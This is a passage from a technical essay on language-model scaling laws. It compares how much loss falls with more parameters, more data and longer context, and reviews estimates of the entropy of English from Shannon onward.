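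Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the older result and then changing one thing at a time. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly, before a correction for batch size (the amount of text processed between parameter updates) lowered it to 0.73.

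| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. This difference exaggerates how quickly the best model size grows with the compute budget.

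Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra text to get past the warmup. The fixed batch size of half a million tokens also hurt small models, because it limited their best runs to a few hundred steps.

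The conjecture about learning-rate decay thus explains little of the gap. Decay lowers the loss, but the final row of the table, which uses no decay, still reproduces the Chinchilla exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by algebra. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found by studying small models and leaving out embeddings. In the Chinchilla series, embeddings make up half the parameters of a model with about 20 million in total, but a negligible share of those in a very large model. The calculation gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refit, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

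They attribute most of the gap to counting, whereas Porian and colleagues found that warmup mattered nearly as much. Porian and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence, since the algebra could not have revealed a problem with warmup. They expect all of these problems to fade as models grow.

The same corrections help explain why the compute exponents differ so much. Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss above E falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), or 0.178 with the refitted constants. When Pearce and Song used this formula to simulate small models, excluded embeddings and fitted a power law without E, they got an exponent of 0.069, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted value of 0.057.

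Omitting the floor has a similar effect on the parameter exponent. With ample data, the slope of total loss in the refitted formula is 0.106 at 100 million parameters, 0.057 at a billion and 0.028 at 10 billion. An exponent of 0.076 for total loss is therefore compatible with one of 0.35 for the loss above the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that omitting the floor can understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

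### Which constants to trust

The compute-splitting exponent, a, is the best established. Hoffmann and colleagues checked it and found 0.50 on a second collection of web pages and 0.53 on code, and the later experiments described above agree. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the Chinchilla data again by another method and found about 0.50, with a confidence interval 0.045 wide.

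Besiroglu and colleagues' constants are a better choice than the original ones for calculations with the full formula, though their individual values are still uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half its value, because changes in β and E can offset a change in B with little effect on the fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this affects forecasts. They fitted a scaling law in the standard way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as the standard fit, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread came from the standard program failing to find the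 best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of 75.

These large factors correspond to small differences in loss. With γ at 0.178, lowering the loss from 0.15 to 0.10 nats above the floor takes about ten times the compute. A disagreement of 0.05 nats over where the floor lies can therefore change a compute forecast tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lists the choice of floor among the main uncertainties in its extrapolations.

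The formula itself is also open to question. Barkeshli and colleagues found that it often fits much worse than separate curves in N for each value of D, and in D for each value of N. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits the Chinchilla data with terms proportional to 1/width, 1/depth and 1/D^(1/3), plus a floor. This form is close to the original formula because, if a model keeps its proportions as it grows, its parameter count outside the embeddings rises as the cube of its width, so 1/width is proportional to N^(−1/3). Exponents of about a third are therefore reasonable working values for both N and D, but the evidence doesn't justify giving them to three decimal places.

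### Training on limited text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model is trained on each token only once. Developers can't always avoid repeating text, and Chinchilla's own 1.4-trillion-token mixture included its main web collection 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Developers also often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and this uses up fresh text sooner.

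In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to repeated data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes their result: up to about four epochs, or passes through the text, cause almost no loss of quality compared with fresh text, and the gains remain meaningful up to about 16 epochs and end at around 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the value of each repetition decays exponentially in their law. The effective amount of data is

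D_eff = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant. With an illustrative R\* of 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5 and 40 are worth 14.9. No number of epochs can be worth more than 16.

In this formula, the benefit of repetition can level off, but repetition never raises the loss. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million unique tokens, and after enough epochs its loss began to rise. The model was overfitting, which means it was learning details of the training text that don't carry over to new text. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues had removed most such runs before fitting their formula.

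How much a model can gain from a fixed set of text therefore depends on how it is kept from overfitting. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats compute as unlimited and looks for the lowest loss obtainable from U unique tokens, after tuning the number of epochs, the learning rate and the regularization (measures that discourage overfitting). A data exponent measured this way describes how loss falls as new text is added, unlike the Chinchilla exponent, which describes how it falls with more single-pass training.

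Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that the Chinchilla formula also puts no upper limit on loss as data shrinks. With 1,000 training tokens, the refitted data term alone is 167 nats, though guessing evenly among a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.4. Bryant proposes a formula that levels off at the loss of an uninformed guess, allows for overfitting and separates unique tokens from the total seen. It extrapolated to larger budgets with the lowest error on every published set of language-model runs in the comparison.

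### What the floor E contains

All of these laws describe models with a fixed training window. Kaplan and colleagues used a window of 1,024 tokens for most of their runs. Pearce and Song give the context length in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study as 2,048 tokens. This matches the window that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) used to train Gopher in *Scaling Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues reused Gopher's training setup with a short list of changes, none of them to the window.

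In their appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues define E as the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach when the number of earlier tokens it sees ranges from zero to the maximum sequence length. E is therefore an average of the conditional entropy H(c) over the positions in a window. This definition is narrower than their description of E as the entropy of natural text, which a recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), repeats.

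E is higher than the entropy rate, the limit of H(c) as c grows, because even the predictions at the end of a window can't use text more than about 2,000 tokens back. A larger model or more training text can't supply the missing words, so E includes the loss that longer context would remove.

The Llama 2 Long 7B curve gives a rough estimate of the amount. If the curve describes the loss at each position, its average over a 2,048-token window is 0.25 nats above its floor. If it describes running averages, the gap is 0.14 nats. Chinchilla used different text and a different tokenizer, so neither gap can be subtracted directly from its fitted E of 1.82. Both gaps are several times E's standard error of 0.03, which covers only the uncertainty of the fit within one setup.

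E, like the floor of a context curve, may also include some model error. If no model in the series had begun to learn a pattern, that pattern would add the same amount to every model's loss, and the fit would include that amount in E.

The exponent for splitting compute, a, seems much less sensitive to the context window. Pearce and Song's tiny models had a context of only 16 tokens and still gave 0.49. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced several of the main results, including the effect of leaving out embeddings, using two-layer transformers with a context of 100 tokens. These results are weaker evidence about α and β themselves, because a depends only on their ratio and would stay at 0.5 if a longer window changed both by the same factor.

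## How much does longer context lower the loss, compared with more parameters or data?

For the 7B Llama 2 Long model at 4,096 tokens, doubling the context lowers the loss less than doubling the parameters would. The context exponents for Llama 2 Long, 0.45 to 0.51, are much larger than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 for parameters, but they apply only to the loss above a floor that longer context can't reduce. The 7B model's fitted loss is 1.66 nats, of which 0.10 is above the floor. Doubling the context removes 27% of that 0.10, or 0.027 nats. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, doubling the parameters would remove 5% of the full 1.66, or 0.085 nats.

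On logarithmic axes, the slope of total loss measures how quickly loss falls as context length or parameter count increases. For the 7B model at 4,096 tokens, the slope with context length is 0.027. Between the 7B and 70B models at the same context length, the slope with parameters is 0.070, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076. The 7B model's context curve is steeper than 0.076 only below about 330 tokens.

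It is more useful to compare parameters, data and context by how much loss, in nats, each can still remove. This matters more than their exponents for the loss above the floor, which are fairly close. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the exponents are 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, compared with 0.45 for context.

### Tenfold increases

Increasing the context from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens lowers the 7B model's fitted loss by 0.06 nats, from 1.66 to 1.60. Keeping the context at 4,096 tokens and switching to the 70B model lowers the loss by 0.25 nats, to 1.41. The 70B model needs only about 270 tokens of context to match the 7B model with 32,768. With about 380, it matches the lowest loss the fit allows the 7B model with any amount of context.

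If Xiong and colleagues fitted running averages, the advantage of model size over context length is even larger. Eight times the context would then lower the loss at a given position by only 0.03 nats, while the gap between the two models would still be 0.24 nats.

All the Llama 2 Long models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the effect of more data has to be estimated another way, here with the refitted Chinchilla formula. For a 7B model trained on 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, ten times the data lowers the loss by an estimated 0.10 nats. For the same model trained on the 2 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 2, ten times the data lowers it by 0.04 nats (0.06 with the formula's original constants).

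| Tenfold increase | Basis of the estimate | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Context, 50 to 500 tokens | Llama 2 Long 7B fit | 0.48 |
| Context, 3,277 to 32,768 tokens | Llama 2 Long 7B fit | 0.07 |
| Parameters, 7 to 70 billion | Llama 2 Long fits at 4,096 tokens | 0.25 |
| Parameters, 7 to 70 billion | Refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.10 |
| Training tokens, 140 billion to 1.4 trillion | Refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.10 |
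| Training tokens, 2 to 20 trillion | Refitted Chinchilla formula | 0.04 |

Which change lowers the loss most therefore depends on the starting point. For a model that sees only 50 tokens, ten times the context lowers the loss more than ten times the parameters or data. According to the Llama fits, adding parameters helps more than extending the context once the starting context exceeds about 210 tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives a smaller gain from parameters, which raises that threshold to about 1,600 tokens. Past a few thousand tokens, parameters help more by either estimate, but extending the context can still lower the loss more than adding data if the model has already trained on trillions of tokens.

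### Why two estimates for model size differ

The two estimates of how much a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss, 0.25 and 0.10 nats, are too far apart to average. Kaplan and colleagues' law, extended well beyond the 1.5-billion-parameter models it was based on, gives 0.33 nats. The disagreement has several possible causes, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

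Differences in the text may partly explain why one gap is 0.25 and the other 0.10. The 7B model's own loss differs by about half a nat between Wikipedia and other web pages, and the advantage of a larger model may vary between them too. The tokenizer also matters, but one that produces 10% more tokens shrinks every gap per token by only about 9%, which is too little to explain the difference.

Training length is a more plausible explanation. Each Llama 2 Long model was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, including the extra 400 billion tokens of long sequences. That is about 340 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and 34 for the 70B. The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter and data terms separately, so it predicts the same loss gap between two model sizes however long they train. If small models benefit less from very long training than the formula predicts, the real gap would be wider. Applying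 the formula to a 70B model also requires extrapolation, since the largest models Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it had 16 billion parameters.

In the Llama fits, loss falls unevenly as model size increases. At 4,096 tokens, it falls by 0.135 nats from 7B to 13B, by 0.051 from 13B to 34B and by 0.063 from 34B to 70B. The middle step is the largest increase in size but gives the smallest gain. Xiong and colleagues trained the two larger models on shorter sequences and at half the learning rate, so the models differ in more than size. An error of a few hundredths of a nat in any one curve would not change the order of the 7B and 70B models, but it would be as large as most of the context gains.

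### Short documents gain nothing

A larger model can predict every token better, but a longer context window helps only with tokens that have more text before them than the shorter window can hold. On a 3,000-token web page, a 32,768-token window provides no more context than a 4,096-token window.

The average gain on longer documents is also smaller than the gain at the end. If the 7B fit gives the loss at each position, a model with a context of 32,768 tokens has a lower loss than one limited to the latest 4,096 by an average of 0.008 nats over a document of 8,192 tokens, because only the second half benefits. Over a document of 32,768 tokens, the average gain is 0.04 nats.

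Long documents are a minority even in text that developers choose for long-context training. In the mixture that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used for 32,000-token training in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, documents shorter than 4,000 tokens supplied 28% of the text, and documents shorter than 32,000 supplied 65%. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that test sets with longer examples reach their lowest loss at longer training windows. Longer context will therefore lower the average loss much less on ordinary web pages than on books or code repositories.

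### The gain for a given amount of compute

So far, ten times the context and ten times the parameters have counted as equal steps. But they don't cost the same. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes

2N + 2 · layers · c · width

operations, where the width is the length of each token's vector. The first term is the work done with the parameters and doesn't depend on context. The second is the work of attention, which grows in proportion to c.

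Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings. Those parameters account for 13.0 billion operations per token. Attention adds 1.1 billion at a context of 4,096 tokens and 8.6 billion at 32,768. Making the context eight times longer therefore raises the total from 14.0 to 21.5 billion operations per token, or about 1.5 times as much compute.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, use a 4 instead of a 2 in the second term because they count both the comparison of the query with the earlier keys and the weighted sum of the values, which take equal work. Their formula gives the cost of a token with c tokens before it. The average token in a window has only half the window before it, so Kaplan and colleagues' formula is about right for the average over a window if the software skips the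 masked positions.

With the larger count, eight times the context takes 2.0 times as much compute per token. The training compute that Xiong and colleagues report implies the same ratio. Training a 7B model took 3.78 × 10^22 operations with 32,768-token sequences throughout, and 2.27 × 10^22 with 4,096-token sequences for the first 80% of training. The long sequences must therefore have taken twice as many operations per token.

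| Context for a 7B model | Fall in loss (nats) | Compute per token, averaged over the window | Compute for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 to 4,096 | 0.157 | × 1.07 | × 1.14 |
| 4,096 to 32,768 | 0.062 | × 1.5 | × 2.0 |
| 32,768 to 262,144 (extrapolated) | 0.024 | × 3.8 | × 5.0 |

Longer context looks much better when measured by compute. The 70B model uses about ten times as much compute per token as the 7B, so it matches the 7B model at 270 tokens of context only by using five to six times the compute. Up to about 4,000 tokens, longer context adds almost no compute, and no plausible increase in parameters could lower the loss by 0.157 nats for 14% more compute.

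The comparison is closer for the next step, to 32,768 tokens, and the evidence doesn't justify a firm ranking. The 13B model with 4,096 tokens of context needs about as much computation for its last token as the 7B model with 32,768 (29 against 30 billion operations). By the Llama fits, the 13B model's loss is 1.53 and the 7B model's is 1.60, so adding parameters lowers the loss more. By the Chinchilla formula, however, doubling a 7B model's parameters would lower the loss by only 0.04 nats, less than the 0.06 from longer context. Averaged over the window, the 13B model also needs about a quarter more computation. Beyond 32,768 tokens, extending the context becomes the worse option for a model of this size and design, because the computation keeps growing in proportion to the length while the gain shrinks.

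Lengthening the context adds proportionally less compute for larger models. A standard transformer has about 12 · layers · width² parameters outside the embeddings, so by the larger count, attention uses as much compute as everything else when c is six times the width. That is 24,576 tokens for the 7B model and 49,152 for the 70B, whose width is 8,192. Xiong and colleagues cite the second figure as their reason for keeping ordinary attention. When they lengthened the 70B model's sequences from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, training slowed by only about 17%.

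These are amounts of compute per token, and they arise at different times. More data adds compute only during training, while more parameters add compute for every token in both training and use. A longer context adds compute mainly when someone supplies a long input, since a model can learn to accept longer input quite late in training. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of Llama 2 7B whose context windows grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens with only 3.4 billion tokens of further training, or 0.17% of the original 2 trillion. Even with the extra attention compute at that length, this would add less than 1% to the training compute.

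Training on long sequences from the start can change the best model size for a fixed compute budget. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained transformers with context windows of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. The best size fell as the window grew, because attention used compute that could otherwise have gone into parameters. It stayed about the same for xLSTM, a design whose compute per token doesn't rise with context length.

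### Memory and newer designs

A longer context can exhaust memory before compute. To avoid recomputing attention for the whole text at every step, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues count the stored numbers as N for the parameters plus 2 · c · layers · (width of the stored keys) for a context of c tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the context takes 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at two bytes each. That adds up to 2.1 gigabytes at 4,096 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 32,768, which is more than the roughly 13 gigabytes for the model itself. Each conversation also needs its own stored context, while many users can share one copy of the parameters.

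Developers can reduce the memory and computation that long context requires by changing how attention works. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, and several query heads can share one set of keys and values. Chen and colleagues looked for the design that needs the least memory and computation to reach a given loss at a given context length. For 128,000 tokens, they compared a model with the head arrangement of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, to a model with 1.8 billion parameters but only 8 query heads and 1 key-value head. Their fits predict that both reach a loss of 2.615 nats, but that the second uses 51% less memory and 58% fewer operations. A model with more parameters and fewer attention heads can therefore be more efficient at long context.

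Current commercial models differ considerably in how much a long context slows them down. The research group Epoch AI measured how long several 2026 models take to begin a reply to prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, adding 10,000 tokens delays the reply by 0.07 seconds when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long and by 0.22 seconds when it is a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the added delay is 0.13 seconds at either length. Epoch AI infers that the Claude models rely much less on attention over the full context.

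Some open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, use full attention in only one layer out of four and a method that needs less compute in the rest. In our 7B example, eight times the context would then take about 1.3 times the compute instead of 2.0, not counting the compute used by the lighter method itself. At 32,768 tokens, extra compute would lower the loss more if spent on context than on parameters by the Chinchilla estimate, and about equally by the Llama estimate. This assumes that the loss curve stays the same, which has to be measured for each design.

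### Do larger models use context better?

The comparison so far treats context and model size as separate, but a larger model might also get more out of the same text. Xiong and colleagues conclude that it does, but their own fits do not support this when the gain is measured in nats. They base the conclusion on the context exponent, which rises from 0.45 for the 7B model to 0.51 for the 70B. The exponent measures proportional change in the excess loss, and the larger model's excess is smaller for most of the curve.

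| Model | Fall in loss, 1 to 50 tokens | 50 to 500 tokens | 4,096 to 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Long 7B | 3.55 | 0.48 | 0.047 |
| Llama 2 Long 13B | 3.52 | 0.43 | 0.037 |
| Llama 2 Long 34B | 3.61 | 0.41 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 Long 70B | 3.76 | 0.41 | 0.032 |

The 70B model gains more than the 7B from the first 50 tokens and less from everything after that. Its lead is widest, at 0.38 nats, after about 10 tokens, then narrows to 0.25 at 4,096 and would end at 0.21 with unlimited context. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that the larger of their much smaller models improved faster over the early tokens, which they took as a sign that larger models can detect patterns from less context. If so, the 70B model gains less from token 500 because it has already extracted more information by token 50.

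In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much models learn from context by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They found it roughly constant across model sizes. The same difference, calculated from Kaplan and colleagues' fits, is 0.34 nats for the smallest model, with about a million parameters, and 0.36 for the largest, with several hundred million. For the Llama fits, it ranges from 0.41 to 0.48 nats. The gain varies little considering how different the models, texts and tokenizers are.

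Small and large models may still use those tokens differently. The larger model starts from a lower loss at token 50, and the last few tenths of a nat may be harder to remove. As a share of the loss at token 50, the gain is 21% for both the 7B and the 70B model, so by that measure they arguably use the context equally well. As a share of the loss above the floor, the 70B model does slightly better, removing 69% against 65% for the 7B model. Larger models use context more effectively only on this last measure, which depends on an extrapolated floor.

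For longer contexts, Chen and colleagues compared the losses of models of several sizes with those of a 150-million-parameter model as context grew. The percentage difference was nearly flat beyond 8,000 tokens, fluctuating by less than 1%. They concluded that the effect of context is largely independent of model size, so they fit their scaling curves at 8,000 tokens and applied them at 128,000.

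Agreement within 1% is good enough for choosing a design, but it is a weak test of whether model size and context length interact. For the Llama 7B model, 1% of the loss is about 0.016 nats, and extending the context from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens lowers the loss by only 0.034 nats. One model's loss could therefore fall 50% more than another's over that range and stay within the 1% band. The Llama fits pass the same test, with the 70B model's loss 14.7% below the 7B model's at 8,192 tokens and 14.3% below at 32,768, even though the 7B model's fitted loss falls about 50% more than the 70B model's over that range.

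### Laws that include context length

No established formula gives loss in terms of N, D and c together, though one would replace most of these piecemeal comparisons. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper on what AI systems gain from better access to information, describes the closest counterparts to the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws as response curves for particular mechanisms.

The simplest candidate would add a context term to the Chinchilla formula:

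L(N, D, c) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + a·c^(−b)

with E now standing for the loss at unlimited context. This predicts that a given increase in context gains the same number of nats at every model size. That is roughly right from 50 to 500 tokens, but from 4,096 to 16,384 the 7B model gains 0.047 nats and the 70B only 0.032. Multiplying a size factor by a context factor would instead predict equal percentage gains. It does well from 50 to 500 tokens, where both models gain 21%, but not from 4,096 to 16,384, where the gains are 2.8% and 2.2%. The mismatches at long range are about a hundredth of a nat, so errors in the fitted curves could account for them. More precise measurements would be needed to choose between the two forms.

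Montgomery and colleagues do fit a law with both training compute and context length, but for scores on tasks. It has the form

score = [1 − exp(−A·(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B·(n/n₀)^β)] × penalty

where n is the length of the prompt, and the penalty takes the score to near zero once the prompt exceeds the model's window. They chose a product because, in their view, extra context helps only as far as a model is able to use it. They fitted the law to 12 versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. The average error was 0.010, 0.037 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

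The product form implies that better-trained models gain more from the same context. With the constants for arithmetic, the compute factor is 0.133 for the 7B model and 0.155 for the 13B, so each added example should raise the 13B model's score by 17% more than the 7B model's. The Llama loss curves show the opposite pattern, but they measure loss given the earlier part of a document, while this law predicts task scores given up to 511 solved examples. Scores need not change in proportion to loss. The law's compute term also comes from only two base models, whose compute differs by a factor of two. The law mostly did well on five other models, but it underestimated Gemma 2 2B's common-sense score by 0.26.

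Two 2026 papers come closer to a law for loss by focusing on the tokens that need distant context. Both use LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that a reference model predicts well with the full text but whose loss rises by more than 2 nats when the model is given only a nearby chunk. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* fits the logarithm of LongPPL, and separately ordinary loss, as the sum of a power of N and a power of D, with no constant term.

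Qiao and colleagues split the data into D_s, the tokens a model sees in an initial stage with 4,000-token sequences, and D_l, those it sees in a later stage with 32,000-token sequences:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^(β_s) + B_l/D_l^(β_l) + C

Qiao and colleagues trained 109 combinations, with 31 to 821 million parameters outside the embeddings. When fitted to the four smaller sizes, the formula predicted the results for the largest with an average error below 2%. The exponents were 0.21 for parameters, 0.22 for short-sequence data and 0.23 for long-sequence data. The constant C was −0.82, and since a loss can't be negative, the formula can't hold at unlimited scale. They present it as a description of the range they tested.

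Their constants allow another comparison in nats, on tokens chosen because they depend on distant text. For the largest model at the largest data budget, ten times the parameters would lower the loss on these tokens by 0.33 nats, ten times the short-sequence data by 0.21, and ten times the long-sequence data by 0.09. The last figure is low partly because there is less long-sequence data to start with, 41 billion tokens against 370 billion tokens of short-sequence data. Each added token of long-sequence data would lower the loss about four times as much as an added token of short-sequence data.

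Model size thus matters a great deal even for predictions that rely on distant context, but it's unclear whether that's because larger models use that context better. The formula describes the loss with the full text visible, so a larger model could have a lower loss just because it predicts better from nearby words. Measuring each model's loss on the same tokens with only the nearby chunk visible would distinguish these explanations. Qiao and colleagues also tried terms in which model size changes the value of long-sequence data. They found that these terms didn't improve the formula's predictions, but note that this rules out only the forms they tested.

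These experiments always use a window of 32,000 tokens, so the formula has no term for context length, c. Shi and colleagues varied both the training window and the amount of data, D, using a six-layer version of GPT-2 and 200 to 750 million tokens. The window with the lowest loss grew as the data grew, which a sum of separate terms for D and c can't reproduce. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* connects the two quantities by writing the loss as a starting value minus the gain from each further token of context, then examining how training changes each gain.

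Training at several window lengths to fit all three variables can produce losses that may not be directly comparable. Beck and colleagues warn of this in their own results, because they packed whole documents into each sequence and longer sequences can hold longer documents, so the text changed along with the window. An alternative would be to use the same window and the same long test documents for every model in an ordinary Chinchilla-style series, and record the loss at each amount of visible context. This would show how loss varies with c as well as N and D, up to the length of the window, without additional training runs.

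## Is the curve set by the text or by the model?

A model's loss with c tokens of context is the conditional entropy of the next token, H(c), plus the model's avoidable error. More context can therefore lower the loss either because distant text carries information about the next token or because the extra text makes up for something the model failed to learn in training. Researchers were estimating H(c) for English decades before they had language models to help, and they already disagreed about whether it ever stops falling as c grows.

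### Guesses, bets and compressed novels

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) starts with tables of letter frequencies. With a 26-letter alphabet, the entropy of the next letter is 4.70 bits if all letters are equally likely, 4.14 given their actual frequencies, 3.56 given the previous letter and about 3.3 given the previous two. No tables existed for longer sequences, so Shannon relied on people, since anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about its statistics.

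In Shannon's experiment, a subject guessed the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until they got it right. An identical twin who made the same guesses could recover the text from the list of guess counts, so the list contains all the information in the passage. Most of the counts are ones, so the list has low entropy, and Shannon could use it to bound the entropy of the text.

In the main experiment, the subject guessed letters in 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. The first guess was right 51% of the time with four letters known and 60% with fourteen. In a similar test with 100 letters known, it was right 80% of the time. Shannon put the entropy at that length between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He tested no lengths between 14 and 100 letters, and none above 100. With 100 samples, each percentage has a standard error of four or five points. Scheibner and colleagues credit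 him with suggesting a plateau at about 100 characters, but he also warns that English may prove even more predictable when structure across paragraphs and chapters is taken into account.

Guesses show how a subject ranks the letters but not how confident the subject is, so Shannon's bounds would not converge on the true entropy even with unlimited guesses. In *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had subjects bet on the next character at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who stakes a share q of their money on the character that occurs multiplies that money by 27q. The growth of the subject's capital therefore gives the average of −log q, which is the cross-entropy loss computed from bets instead of a model's probabilities.

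Dębowski (2018), in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, separates psychological methods, such as Shannon's guessing game, from computational ones. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* combines the two by having a compression program play Shannon's game on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The program compresses the first 10,000 characters to 3.03 bits per character, the first 100,000 to 2.38, and the whole novel of 731,361 to 2.06. The last figure lies about 60% of the way from the lower to the upper bound that Shannon's method gives for the same program. If human guesses behave similarly, Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter suggests an entropy of about 1.0.

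Much of the fall from 3.03 to 2.06 bits, however, comes from the compressor's error shrinking, so the fall does not measure H(c). Scheibner and colleagues point out that a compressor has to learn English from the novel itself, while a language model has learned it in advance.

### What a zero entropy rate would mean

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's dozen or so estimates on logarithmic axes and saw a roughly straight line. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he conjectured that the total entropy of a passage of n characters grows in proportion to √n. Each character would then add less information than the one before, and H(c) would fall toward zero as 1/√c. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* notes that Shannon was not convinced of any particular law for long passages.

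The entropy rate, the limit of H(c) as c grows, would then be zero. No finite amount of context would make text fully predictable, and a longer book would always contain more information than a shorter one, but a reader with enough context could in principle remove almost all of the loss. Taken literally, the law implies that long texts contain oddly little information. If H(c) is 1.3 bits per character at 100 characters and falls as 1/√c, a novel of a million characters contains about 26,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes, the size of two pages of uncompressed text.

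*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the original conjecture as too strong by current standards. The relaxed version keeps a positive entropy rate h and applies the power law only to what is left over:

entropy of n characters ≈ h·n + A·n^β

The entropy of the next character is the amount this total grows when that character is added, or about h + βA·n^(β−1). This is a power law with a floor, where the floor is h and the context exponent b is 1 − β. Later researchers fitted β at about 1/2 for texts and 1/4 for classical music, according to *On Hilberg's Law*. A β of 1/2 gives a b of 0.5, within the range of 0.45 to 0.51 found for Llama 2 Long. The match is suggestive, but the researchers measured letters over short distances, and fitted exponents change with the range of the data.

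*Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) acknowledges that most researchers suppose the entropy rate is positive, but it constructs random sources whose rate is zero. These sources show that Hilberg's original law is mathematically possible, but not that English follows it. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) still lists the question as open. It finds that certain other entropy measures grow roughly as a power of the logarithm of passage length, which is slower than any power law. Those measures give extra weight to common patterns and are never larger than Shannon's entropy, so their slow growth does not settle whether Shannon's rate is zero.

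No finite measurement can settle it either, since a curve that is still falling at its last point may level off later.

### Web text at 10,000 characters

Scheibner and colleagues returned to Shannon's question with four transformers: OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves on at least a hundred times less data than the others. On C4 web pages, all four had losses within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four agreed almost perfectly, and the fall in loss showed no sign of leveling off at around 10,000. Their own model did somewhat worse and improved more slowly at long context, and they could measure its loss only up to 2,048 tokens.

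The loss falls far more slowly than Hilberg's original law predicts. Under that law, going from 1,000 to 10,000 characters would cut the loss by 68%. Scheibner and colleagues think their curves are consistent with a loss that eventually falls to zero, but only if it falls much more slowly than measurements over shorter lengths suggested.

OLMo's loss on poetry was much higher than on web pages or Wikipedia, and it appeared to plateau while loss on the other two kept falling. Poems may contain fewer long-range clues. But the poetry samples were about 8,000 characters long, so many of them may have run from one poem into the next. Scheibner and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models had seen less text of some kinds in training, in which case the plateau would reflect the model's training rather than the text itself.

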